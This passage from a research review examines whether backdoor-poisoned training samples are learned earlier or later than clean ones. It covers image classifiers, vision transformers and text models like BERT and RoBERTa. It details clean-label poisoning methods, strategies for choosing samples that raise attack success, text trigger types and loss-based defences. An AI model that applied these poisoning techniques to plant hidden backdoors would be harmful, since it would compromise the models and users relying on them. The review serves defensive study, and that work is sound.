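When a poisoned image of a bird keeps the label "bird", a network can fit it by recognising the bird, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues showed this by adding the BadNets pattern to ordinary images of the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, which must mean 25% of that class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same explanation for text.

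The size of the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p, where p is the label's probability, and it measures how strongly each sample pushes the network towards its label. The values of p are invented.

| Triggered image labelled "bird" | p from the picture alone | Push towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Frog (dirty-label) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary bird | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bird that is hard to recognise | 0.30 | 0.70 |

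The network can learn the trigger only from the remaining push, which is almost five times as strong for the frog as for the ordinary bird. At the start of training, p is about 0.1 for every image, so the trigger and the bird's own features compete on similar terms.

The share of a class's images that carry the trigger affects how the trigger competes with the class's natural features during training. If 500 of 5,000 bird images carry it, the network can learn what birds look like from all 5,000 but can learn the trigger from only 500. If all 5,000 carry it, the trigger appears on every bird image and on no others, and it varies much less than the birds do.

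### Making the pictures harder

For the adversarial-noise version of their attack, Turner and colleagues look for the altered image x' that solves

maximise L(x', y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss of a separately trained classifier, y the true label and ε a limit on the size of the change. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested the version that uses an image generator instead, on 25% of the target class. Without a defence, it succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

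Damaging the image makes its loss start higher than an undamaged image's, but it can also push the network to learn the trigger sooner, after which the loss drops quickly. Whether the poisoned curve lies above or below the clean one depends on which effect is larger at the time.

An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to classify instead of making them harder. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) ranks images by EL2N, the Euclidean distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct one-hot label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one other class 0.1, the score is 0.14. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.13. With the sinusoid trigger on 10% of the target class, a ResNet-18 learned the backdoor better when the poisoned images were harder.

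*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. The table shows attack success rates for a patch, a blended trigger and a trigger that reduces the number of shades of blue.

| Images chosen by | Patch | Blended | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
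| Chance | 37.24% | 53.41% | 1.37% |
| High loss | 52.71% | 59.43% | 28.02% |
| Many forgetting events | 71.74% | 71.05% | 74.39% |
| Forgetting and variety of wrong predictions (best version) | 82.13% | 84.88% | 82.54% |

With the blue trigger and the same number of poisoned samples, the backdoor ranged from almost absent to strong depending on which images the attacker chose. The hard images would have had a high loss early in training even without a trigger, so a negative loss gap at that stage may reflect only that choice.

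These poisoned samples may not keep a high loss, though. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' defence, which isolates low-loss samples, against attacks that poisoned 3% of CIFAR-10. When the poisoned images were chosen by forgetting events, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 52.9% to 8.4% with the patch and from 76.1% to 9.2% with the blended trigger. It probably isolated some of the poisoned images, so at least those had reached a low loss.

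Small differences in clean-label success rates mean little. In the same paper, the patch on randomly chosen images succeeded 37.24% of the time in one comparison and 20.47% in another, both at a 1% poisoning rate, and only 18.8% in a third comparison at a 3% poisoning rate.

### The measured curves

Using a stated poisoning rate of 10%, Li and colleagues found that the training loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs for Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. The loss took longer to fall that low for the attack with a sinusoidal trigger.

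Surprisingly, the attack with damaged images was the faster one. The network may have been pushed strongly towards the trigger, or the damage itself may have helped. The poisoned images carried adversarial noise as well as a grid pattern, and if only airplanes had that noise, the network could have used it as a second trigger.

Alex and colleagues used far fewer poisoned images, 500 for the sinusoid attack and 25 for Narcissus. The loss on Narcissus samples fell below the loss on clean samples at about epoch 10, after only 250 exposures to poisoned images. When Alex and colleagues combined seven attacks in one dataset, the Narcissus samples again started with a higher loss than clean samples and ended with a lower one.

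An average loss over 25 images is imprecise. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.04 for 500 images. A small early difference could therefore be due to which images the attack happened to use, although the same pattern in two runs makes this less likely.

Removing the 15% of samples with the lowest loss cut Narcissus's success rate from 99.93% to 4.99% when all seven attacks were present, so nearly all of its samples must have been in that group. When Narcissus was the only attack, the rate rose from 75.60% to 81.59%. Most of its samples may still have been removed in that case, because the attack may need only a few. Wu, Sun and colleagues reached a 96.12% success rate using Narcissus on only two carefully chosen images.

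Alex and colleagues don't say whether the sinusoid (striped) samples had a higher or lower loss than clean ones. The attack's success rate rose after they removed the low-loss samples, from 18.90% to 39.07% when it was used alone and from 45.36% to 62.86% when it was used alongside the others. In the combined run, it still succeeded 18.59% of the time after they removed the 70% of samples with the most unusual loss trajectories. Many striped images may have had ordinary trajectories because the network learned their labels from the picture rather than the stripes. However, the stripes on the test images were twice as strong as those in training, and might mislead even a network without a backdoor.

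Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a shallow branch to their network and compared the gradients reaching it and the main branch. On sinusoid samples, the shallow branch's gradient grew to more than 1,000 times the main branch's, compared with over 20 times for BadNets. They interpret this as the shallow branch taking over the backdoor.

For clean-label samples, the main branch's gradient could also vanish because that branch had confidently recognised the picture. If a branch gives the label a probability p, the gradient on its output for that label is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, a factor of 2,500. The ratio between the branches' gradients therefore doesn't show which branch had the lower loss or whether either relied on the trigger.

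### What does "10% poisoning" mean?

On CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of the training set. A clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the whole set must put its trigger on every image of the target class, while one that poisons 10% of the class alters only 500 images. For classes of equal size,

share of target class = share of whole set × number of classes.

Wu, Sun and colleagues point out that a clean-label attack that poisons 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set has to poison the whole target class, because the dataset has 100 classes.

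Barni and colleagues and *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) report poisoned samples as a share of the target class. Alex and colleagues report them as a share of the whole set. Li and colleagues write that they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and don't give a separate definition for clean-label attacks.

Zhu and colleagues define the poisoning rate in two ways. Their general definition is the poisoned share of the whole training set, with a default of 10%. For clean-label attacks, they instead use the poisoned share of the target class, and an appendix gives this rate as 50% for the sinusoid and label-consistent attacks in their main comparison. They chose 50% because at 10% the two attacks succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time, respectively.

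The table gives the rates as numbers of images. These numbers are based on a literal reading of Li and colleagues' wording and on the assumption that Zhu and colleagues' figures at 10% are for CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Stated rate | Altered images | Share of target class | Sinusoid success | Label-consistent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10% of whole set | 5,000 | 100% | 99.46% | 99.83% |
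| Zhu and colleagues | 50% of target class | 2,500 | 50% | 70.50% | 95.44% |
| Li and colleagues | 1% of whole set | 500 | 10% | 62.13% | 54.39% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% of target class | 500 | 10% | 48.18% | 1.78% |
| Alex and colleagues | 1% of whole set | 500 | 10% | 18.90% | – |

The 1% and 10% figures from the two laboratories describe the same number of altered images. Without the conversion, the attacks would seem to work better at 1% than at 10%. The two laboratories' sinusoid results are fairly close after conversion, but their label-consistent results still differ by a factor of 30.

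A success rate of 1.78% means there was essentially no backdoor. A clean network that misclassifies 10% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would assign about 1.1% of them to the target class. Both laboratories mainly used a WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10, so the network is unlikely to explain the difference. Stronger adversarial noise or a different patch could explain it. Cropping could also matter, and Turner and colleagues recommend repeating the pattern in all four corners so that cropping never removes all of it.

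The literal reading of Li and colleagues' percentages is more likely than the alternative, that they meant shares of the target class. Under the alternative, their 1% attacks would have altered only 50 images, yet the sinusoid would have succeeded more often than it did with 500 images in the other two experiments. Barni and colleagues also found on handwritten digits that success fell rapidly when they altered less than 20% of the class.

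The accuracy figures leave some doubt about whether every training airplane carried a trigger. If they all did, the network might have come to depend on the trigger and failed on ordinary airplanes, a risk that Barni and colleagues describe. If Li and colleagues' network had kept its clean-training accuracy of 89.12% on the other nine classes and missed every airplane, its overall accuracy would have been 80.2%. Li and colleagues measured 84.16% for the sinusoid attack and 83.43% for the label-consistent attack. After the defence, these rose to 88.27% and 89.03%, which would require the network to recognise most ordinary airplanes. It could have learned to do so from the altered images, which still showed airplanes, but the result would be easier to explain if some of the training airplanes had no trigger.

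If the attack did alter every airplane, the fast drop in Li and colleagues' curves is an extreme case, because the trigger would have predicted the class perfectly. Adding the same trigger to only a tenth of the airplanes could produce a very different curve.

### The missing baseline

For clean-label attacks, the usual loss gap can be split into a part that reflects the difficulty of the target class and a part that compares images of the same class:

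loss gap = (all clean − clean target class) + (clean target class − poisoned),

where each term is an average loss at the same point in training. In these invented examples, the two parts have opposite signs.

| Target class | All clean | Clean target class | Poisoned | Usual gap | Gap within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Automobiles | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

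The poisoned cat images seem slow to learn only because cats are a difficult class. Although the poisoned automobile images seem quick to learn, the network fits them less well than clean automobile images.

Real classes differ this much in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data had a test accuracy of 82.9% on cats and 96.0% on automobiles, so its error rate was more than four times as high on cats. Its accuracy on airplanes, the target class in Li and colleagues' experiment, was 90.8%, very close to the average of 91.1%. Class difficulty therefore probably had little effect on Li and colleagues' curves, though final test accuracy is only a rough guide to training loss in the first epochs.

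Alex and colleagues chose each target class at random, so the effect could be larger in their experiment. If the Narcissus target was a difficult class, that could explain why its poisoned samples had a higher loss than clean ones before epoch 10, but not why they had a lower loss afterwards.

Neither group reports a loss curve for clean images of the target class alone. Alex and colleagues could have plotted one for the sinusoid attack, since 4,500 images of the target class had no stripes. Li and colleagues may have had no unaltered airplane images. If so, they would have needed to train a second network on the same data without the trigger.

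A second network would also provide a better baseline when the attacker damages the images or picks hard ones, because ordinary images of the same class are then easier than the poisoned ones. For the label-consistent attack, the second network's training set would keep the adversarial noise and leave out only the corner pattern. Any difference between the two networks' losses on those images, averaged over several random seeds, would then come from the pattern.

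## Does the gap appear in vision transformers?

All the loss curves described so far come from convolutional networks. No published curves appear to track poisoned and clean training loss separately in a vision transformer. The closest measurement comes from a transformer cut down to a single block, where most poisoned CIFAR-10 samples had lower losses than nearly all the clean ones. Other experiments measured attack success, which shows that transformers learn backdoors but not how early the loss on poisoned samples falls. Most of the transformers in those experiments also started from pre-trained weights, which could shrink a loss gap in any type of network.

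### How a vision transformer reads an image

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter covers a few neighbouring pixels and uses the same weights everywhere, so information from distant parts of the image only comes together in later layers. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. (The usual name for the squares is patches, but "tiles" avoids confusion with patch triggers.) A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. In every block of the network, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others:

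attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

where Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the tokens and d is the length of each row of K. The softmax term sets how much each token takes from each of the others, and it depends on the image. Many ViTs add a class token, which collects information from the whole image and provides the final prediction. It can take in information from a trigger in the far corner as early as the first block.

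### A loss ranking in a one-block transformer

The measurement closest to a loss gap comes from *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024; not the Li who is first author of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*). The defence uses a small transformer, the first block of a pre-trained ViT-Small, to pick out suspicious samples before a full-sized one learns from them. Li trained the small transformer for 10 epochs on poisoned CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, then selected the 10% of samples with the lowest cross-entropy loss. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

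| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets images among the 5,000 lowest losses | ISSBA images among the 5,000 lowest losses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 747 | 790 | 100 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,949 | 2,339 | 250 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,639 | 4,723 | 500 |
| 15% | 7,500 | 4,988 | 5,000 | 750 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, more than 92% of the poisoned samples were in the lowest tenth of losses, along with less than 1% of the clean ones. That makes a positive loss gap likely, although the ranking doesn't give the average loss for either group. At 2%, about a quarter of the BadNets samples had losses outside the lowest tenth, so the separation was weaker at lower rates, as in convolutional networks. The ranking comes from a single point in training, after 50,000 exposures at the 10% rate, so it doesn't show when the separation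 began.

The separation also depends on the small network being weak. Li chose a single block because it can learn a trigger but little about ordinary images, which keeps the clean losses high. When Li used more blocks, the small network made high-confidence predictions on more clean images, and the defence made the full-sized network unlearn them. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the full-sized network's clean accuracy was 98.2% when the small network had one block, 56.1% when it had two and 18.0% when it had three.

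These figures used a confidence cutoff of 0.95. With three blocks and a cutoff of 0.998, clean accuracy recovered to 92.8% and the attack success rate was 0.8%. So the three-block network must still have been more confident about most poisoned samples than about most clean ones, but the difference was small. If the predicted class matches the label, the two cutoffs correspond to losses of 0.051 and 0.002. A full ViT-Small has 12 blocks, and Li didn't test the filter beyond three.

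A full network may also process the trigger differently. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) measured the average change a trigger makes to a trained network's internal signals, then added that change to clean images at one layer at a time. With ISSBA in a 12-block ViT-Base, adding the change to the class token started to produce the target class only around layer 5 or 6. Li's network separated most ISSBA samples with one block, so it probably relied on a simpler clue or used the same clue differently.

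The separation varied between datasets too. On Tiny-ImageNet, the one-block network gave a confidence above 0.95 to 87.4% of BadNets samples and 0.2% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 95.0% and 5.6%. But on GTSRB, Li found that clean traffic signs were only slightly harder to learn than signs with the ISSBA trigger, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. Li attributes this to traffic signs being easy to classify. Training on GTSRB also used a learning rate five times as high and half as many epochs as on the other datasets.

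Li also tested the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* defence on a full ViT-Small. After the defence, the average attack success rate over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 58.2%. This result is not evidence for or against a loss gap, because Li skipped the step that selects low-loss samples and supplied only poisoned samples for unlearning. Li had first checked on CIFAR-10 that the defence's modified training could accurately pick out BadNets samples, which is weak evidence that they can also stand out in a full-sized transformer.

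### Attack success in trained transformers

Fully trained ViTs are about as vulnerable to backdoors as convolutional networks. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao et al., 2022) compared ViT and its variant DeiT with the convolutional networks VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT. All five started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the attacker poisoned less than 10% of the new training data. The table shows attack success rates with BadNets.

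| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.47% | 97.82% | 96.95% | 97.17% | 97.09% |
| GTSRB | 96.46% | 95.62% | 91.21% | 94.33% | 94.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.02% | 95.77% | 88.57% | 96.16% | 96.94% |

Doan and colleagues write that attack success on ViTs was above 96% on all datasets, which is true of the original ViT, but success on DeiT was slightly below 96% on two of them. WaNet succeeded at least 98% of the time on every network and dataset.

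At lower poisoning rates, some transformers don't learn the trigger at all. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned (continued training) three pre-trained ViTs on ImageNet data poisoned with BadNets. The networks each have 12 blocks but differ in width, the number of values that represent each tile.

| Network | Width | Success at 1% poisoning | Success at 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 0.19% | 97.89% |
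| ViT-Small | 384 | 0.15% | 98.12% |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 97.02% | 97.27% |

One percent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, so the models saw that many poisoned samples in a single epoch. Li and colleagues' convolutional network had fitted six attacks on CIFAR-10 after only 10,000 exposures to poisoned samples, but the two smaller ViTs didn't learn the trigger. Their loss on the poisoned samples should therefore have stayed high unless they memorised thousands of wrong labels, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that loss.

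Attack success also varied at a 1% poisoning rate in the ViT-Base networks that Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, with some attacks succeeding only 40% to 70% of the time. A low-frequency attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in every available ViT.

Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny-ImageNet, using 5 epochs for BadNets and 20 for WaNet to get high enough attack success rates. This suggests that transformers, like convolutional networks, take longer to learn WaNet's warp than BadNets' patch. The epoch counts don't show whether transformers learn either trigger before they learn the clean images.

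### Defences designed for convolutional networks

Karayalçin and colleagues, citing Wu and colleagues' benchmark, write that defences effective on convolutional networks do much worse on ViTs. They argue that researchers understand too little about how transformers represent backdoors, and note that some detection methods analyse convolutional channels and so can't be applied directly to transformers. They don't give training loss as a reason for the worse performance.

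*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, reports a similar weakness and attributes it to the defences being tuned for convolutional networks. In one comparison on ViT-Base, attack success fell only to about 51%. On ImageNet, however, the defence Metasift brought attack success close to zero on the same type of network, so the weakness isn't universal.

A missing loss gap could explain why a defence that ranks samples by loss fails, but not why defences that repair a network after training without using the training losses fail. To test whether the missing gap is the cause, an experimenter would have to count how many of the lowest-loss samples are poisoned in the full transformer, before any unlearning.

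### Architecture or pre-training?

A fine-tuned ViT differs from a convolutional network trained from scratch in both architecture and pre-training. Pre-training matters because loss can't fall below zero, so the loss gap can't exceed the average clean loss. If a pre-trained network's clean loss falls to 0.10 during the first epoch, the gap can't exceed 0.10 after that, however quickly the network learned the trigger. A curve with one point per epoch could miss a large gap that opened and closed within the first few hundred updates.

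When a network is fine-tuned on its pre-training task, the gap can start out negative, because the network already classifies most clean images correctly but gives the attacker's label a very low probability. If that probability is 0.0001, for example, the loss on a poisoned sample is 9.2. With a new dataset and a new final layer, both groups start with about the same loss, but the pre-trained features can make the clean loss fall quickly.

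To separate the effects of architecture and pre-training, an experimenter would need to train a transformer and a convolutional network, each once from scratch and once from pre-trained weights. All four networks should use the same poisoned data, and the two pre-trained ones should share a pre-training dataset. The experimenter would measure the losses on poisoned and clean samples with the weights fixed, perhaps every 20 updates. If pre-training shrinks the gap, both pre-trained networks should have smaller gaps than their counterparts trained from scratch. If architecture matters, the gaps in the two networks trained from scratch should differ. Fine-tuning usually uses a much lower learning rate than training from scratch, so the experimenter would also have to vary the learning rate.

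Training a transformer from scratch is difficult because large ViTs overfit small datasets, which is why Doan and colleagues used pre-trained weights. A large ViT could also memorise the poisoned samples. A small ViT or a large dataset would reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues already include ViT-Base in their benchmark, along with three convolutional networks and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, but the loss curves described earlier come from their PreAct-ResNet18.

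Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made part of this comparison in *You Are Catching My Attention*. They fine-tuned pre-trained transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet for one epoch, with 10% of the images poisoned, then measured attack success. The patch trigger was a white 16 × 16 square that either filled one tile exactly or covered a quarter of each of four tiles. The blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture.

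| Network | Square filling one tile | Square across four tiles | Blend ratio 0.02 | Blend ratio 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53% | 92.43% | 94.83% | 99.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08% | 94.58% | 94.73% | 99.89% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 96.29% | 91.07% | 21.21% | 91.48% |
| DeiT-Small | 96.30% | 94.04% | 21.64% | 94.81% |

The transformers learned the square better when it filled a tile. Yuan and colleagues explain that such a trigger draws much more of the network's attention. The square's position made little difference to the ResNets. The faintest blended trigger worked far better on the ResNets, but that run also lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.1% to 58.7%, while DeiT-Tiny lost less than a percentage point. The same learning rate seems to have changed the ResNet much more, so the transformers may just have needed more updates.

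An epoch at this rate includes about 128,000 exposures, so any early loss gap could have appeared and closed before Yuan and colleagues measured attack success. As in Alex and colleagues' experiment, the blended trigger was also stronger in testing than in training, in this case at least five times as strong.

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, came closer to isolating the effect of architecture by training two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on ImageNet. One used self-attention, and the other used layers that mix image patches in the same way for every image. BadNets succeeded 69.0% of the time with self-attention and 54.4% without it, while WaNet succeeded 27.4% of the time with it and 20.4% without. The version without self-attention was also less accurate on clean images, at 72.7% compared with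 78.2%.

"From scratch" probably refers only to the clean training that came before the attack. In their main experiment, Subramanya and colleagues froze each network and trained only its final layer on the poisoned data. If they did the same here, neither version learned its features and the trigger at the same time, unlike the convolutional networks in the earlier loss experiments.

The closest comparison for pre-training uses a convolutional network. Zhu and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet with a randomly initialized one, plotting how each represented CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the pre-trained network but were mixed in with the clean ones in the other. They conclude that clean and backdoor learning are already largely separate when fine-tuning starts. If so, pre-training could speed up learning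 of both the trigger and the clean images, and its effect on the loss gap would depend on which it speeds up more.

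## Does the gap appear in text models?

Text models, like image classifiers, can learn poisoned samples either before or after clean ones. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a language model learned its main task first and the trigger afterwards. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, found that the loss on poisoned samples was far below the loss on clean samples after only 300 updates. They measured this on a small classifier attached to a frozen model's lower layers, which explains much of the difference between the two results. In models that write whole responses, the average loss also depends on the length and wording of the response, so a gap can appear even if the model hasn't learned the trigger.

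### Triggers in text

Most of the experiments use SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives several poisoned versions of one favourable sentence, all labelled negative by the attacks. The Bible-style version below is invented.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| None | it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant |
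| Word | the same sentence with "tq" after "affair" |
| Sentence | the same sentence followed by "I watched this movie" |
| Syntax | when it hits its mark, it's brilliant |
| Synonyms | "hits" becomes "touches", and "it" becomes "sediment" |
| Style | Verily it is a scattered work, yet when it striketh true it shineth |

The word attack inserts one or more rare strings from a short list, such as "tq", "cf" and "mn". The syntactic attack uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite every poisoned sentence to fit one unusual template, in this case a subordinate clause, a comma and a main clause. For the synonym attack, the attacker trains a model to choose the replacement words, some of which are odd. Inserted words and sentences leave the rest of the input unchanged, like a patch on an image, while syntax and style triggers change the whole sentence.

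### The task first, then the trigger

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model with 12 layers, on three datasets: SST-2, AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and a hate-speech dataset. They poisoned all three using rare words or a syntactic template as the trigger, and on SST-2 they also tried an inserted sentence and Bible style. They restricted training by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or fewer adjustable parameters. In most cases this lowered attack success much more than clean accuracy. The table shows results on SST-2 after ten epochs.

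| Learning rate | Clean accuracy, sentence attack | Attack success, sentence | Clean accuracy, style attack | Attack success, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.78% | 100% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.45% | 77.85% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

The model learned the trigger soon after the clean task. With the inserted-sentence trigger and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, clean accuracy was 90.77% and attack success was 35.20% after one epoch. After two epochs, they were 93.03% and 86.95%.

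Limiting the parameters had a stronger effect on word triggers. Zhu and colleagues froze RoBERTa's weights and trained small added modules, generating all the modules' weights from a narrow layer. On SST-2, narrowing this layer from 32 units to 4 reduced attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%, but clean accuracy only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

They also tracked both measures during a training run with a layer of 256 units, wide enough to learn the attack. Clean accuracy rose first. At an early checkpoint, negative sentences with a trigger appeared among ordinary negative sentences in a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representations. By a later checkpoint, the triggered sentences had formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

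These results are about test sentences, but they put a limit on the loss. With two classes, any triggered sentence that the model doesn't assign to the target class has a loss above ln 2 = 0.69. If 91.89% of triggered sentences fall in this group, as with the 4-unit layer, their average loss is at least

0.9189 × 0.69 = 0.64.

A model that classifies 93.68% of clean sentences correctly would normally have a much lower clean loss, so the loss gap on test sentences was almost certainly negative. It was probably negative on the training sentences too, since a model this restricted has little capacity to memorise them.

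Zhu and colleagues argue that the model first learns patterns that most of the training data share. To test this without a trigger, they mixed the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, a film review dataset, with 464 articles from AG News. After one epoch, accuracy was 93.68% on the reviews and 83.92% on the news. After ten, it was 94.95% and 92.79%. The model learned the rarer task more slowly even though none of the data was poisoned, so rarity alone can delay learning.

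The model learns the trigger later because clean samples contribute little to the gradient once it has fitted them. As in image classifiers, the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to its label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose 10% of the samples are poisoned, and p has reached 0.95 on the clean ones but is still 0.05 on the poisoned ones. The clean samples then contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the average gradient size, and the poisoned ones contribute 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

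*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2024) reports the same order in several models that write or repair code. The paper attributes the late overfitting to cross-entropy, which it says has an unbounded gradient when the model disagrees with a label. This is true of the gradient with respect to p, the probability the model gives the label, which is −1/p. But the gradient with respect to the label's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so it stays near 1 for a poisoned sample the model hasn't learned.

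### A classifier that learned the trigger first

Tang and colleagues also used RoBERTa-base and SST-2, and poisoned 5% of the samples using the word "bb" or Bible-style text as the trigger. They froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of one of its layers, repeating this for different layers. The classifier had one transformer layer and an output layer.

When the classifier took its input from layer 1 or layer 4, it had fitted the samples containing "bb" after 300 updates, while its loss on clean samples was still much higher. At a batch size of 32, 300 updates amount to about 480 exposures, far fewer than the 10,000 after which Li and colleagues found near-zero poisoned loss on CIFAR-10. On validation data, classifiers that took their input from any layer up to layer 4 had an extremely low loss on poisoned samples for both triggers.

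The lower layers of a language model mostly represent words, phrases and some grammar, while the higher layers represent meaning more clearly. A classifier that reads layer 1 can detect the trigger "bb", but it can't easily classify a sentence that is positive overall and contains a criticism such as "scattershot". Its loss on clean samples therefore stays high however long it trains, which almost guarantees a large gap between clean and poisoned loss. The one-block vision transformer that Li used to filter images separated poisoned samples for a similar reason.

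Tang and colleagues' curve shows that a trigger is easy to find in the lower layers, but not that the full model would use it before learning to judge sentiment. During full fine-tuning of RoBERTa, the output layer takes its input from the top layer, where pre-training has already made praise fairly easy to distinguish from criticism.

### How well do the two findings fit together?

Both experiments restricted the model, but with opposite effects. Tang and colleagues' classifier had access to the words but to little of the text's meaning. Zhu and colleagues' modules could adjust the whole model, but only in a few coordinated ways, and the most useful adjustment was probably to bring out the sentiment already represented in the upper layers. Training only a few parameters can therefore favour either the trigger or the task, depending on which signals those parameters can use.

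These two experiments don't settle what happens in ordinary fine-tuning, because neither tracked a whole language model's training loss on poisoned and clean samples separately. Three other groups came closer to measuring this, and all of their results suggest that models learn the trigger more easily than the clean task.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, trained small modules throughout a frozen BERT language model, using SST-2 with five rare words as triggers. The loss on poisoned samples fell faster and ended lower than the loss on clean samples, whether the modules came after BERT's layers or ran alongside them. Since these modules could use the upper layers, the restriction to lower layers can't explain every positive gap. But the attacker controlled the training, and in the main experiments half of the samples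 in the poisoned dataset carried a trigger, so the trigger was much more common than in Zhu and colleagues' work, where it was rare.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, trained BERT-base on SST-2 with word and sentence triggers. They separated the model's output into a low-frequency part, which changes slowly as the input changes, and a high-frequency part. For the low-frequency part, they measured

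relative error = ‖y − t‖ / ‖t‖,

where y is the model's output and t the output that the labels call for. On poisoned samples the error fluctuated at first and then dropped rapidly, while on clean samples it declined gradually. They explain this by the tendency of neural networks to fit low frequencies first. A backdoor is almost entirely low-frequency by construction, because every triggered sentence calls for the same output. The argument explains why a trigger is a simple rule to learn, but says nothing about how often the model needs to see it, and relative error isn't training loss.

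He and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT-base for three epochs with 20% of the samples poisoned, and recorded the probability p of each sample's label after each epoch. They ranked the samples by the average of 1/(1 − p). With word triggers on SST-2, almost all of the top 5% were poisoned.

A high score doesn't show that a sample was learned early, because a single very confident epoch can dominate the average. If p is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.999 in the three epochs, the average score is 337 and the average loss is 0.27. If p is 0.98 in every epoch, the score is only 50, although the average loss is lower, at 0.02. He et al. also ranked samples by the plain average of p, which is closer to a ranking by loss. In tests with inserted sentences and synonyms on two datasets, only a small fraction of the top 1% were clean, so the samples that a fully fine-tuned BERT fitted most confidently were mostly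 poisoned, at least at this high poisoning rate.

| Experiment | Trained part | Poisoning rate | Measure | Learned sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | all of RoBERTa, or added modules | 2.5% to 20% | test accuracy and attack success | clean |
| Tang and colleagues | classifier on frozen RoBERTa layers | 5% | loss | poisoned |
| Gu and colleagues | modules in frozen BERT | 50% in main experiments | loss | poisoned |
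| Wu and colleagues | BERT | – | low-frequency error | poisoned |
| He and colleagues | all of BERT | 20% | label probability | probably poisoned |

The number of exposures may explain much of the remaining difference. He et al. used a version of SST-2 with 67,349 training samples, so a 20% poisoning rate gives about 13,470 exposures per epoch. Zhu et al. used 6,920 sentences, so a 10% rate gives 692. After one epoch, He et al.'s model had therefore seen about 20 times as many poisoned samples as Zhu et al.'s. The learning rate and pre-training probably matter as well. Zhu et al. found that an image network pre-trained on ImageNet also learned a patch late when they used a low learning rate. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time while tracking the loss of a whole language model.

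### Which text triggers come early?

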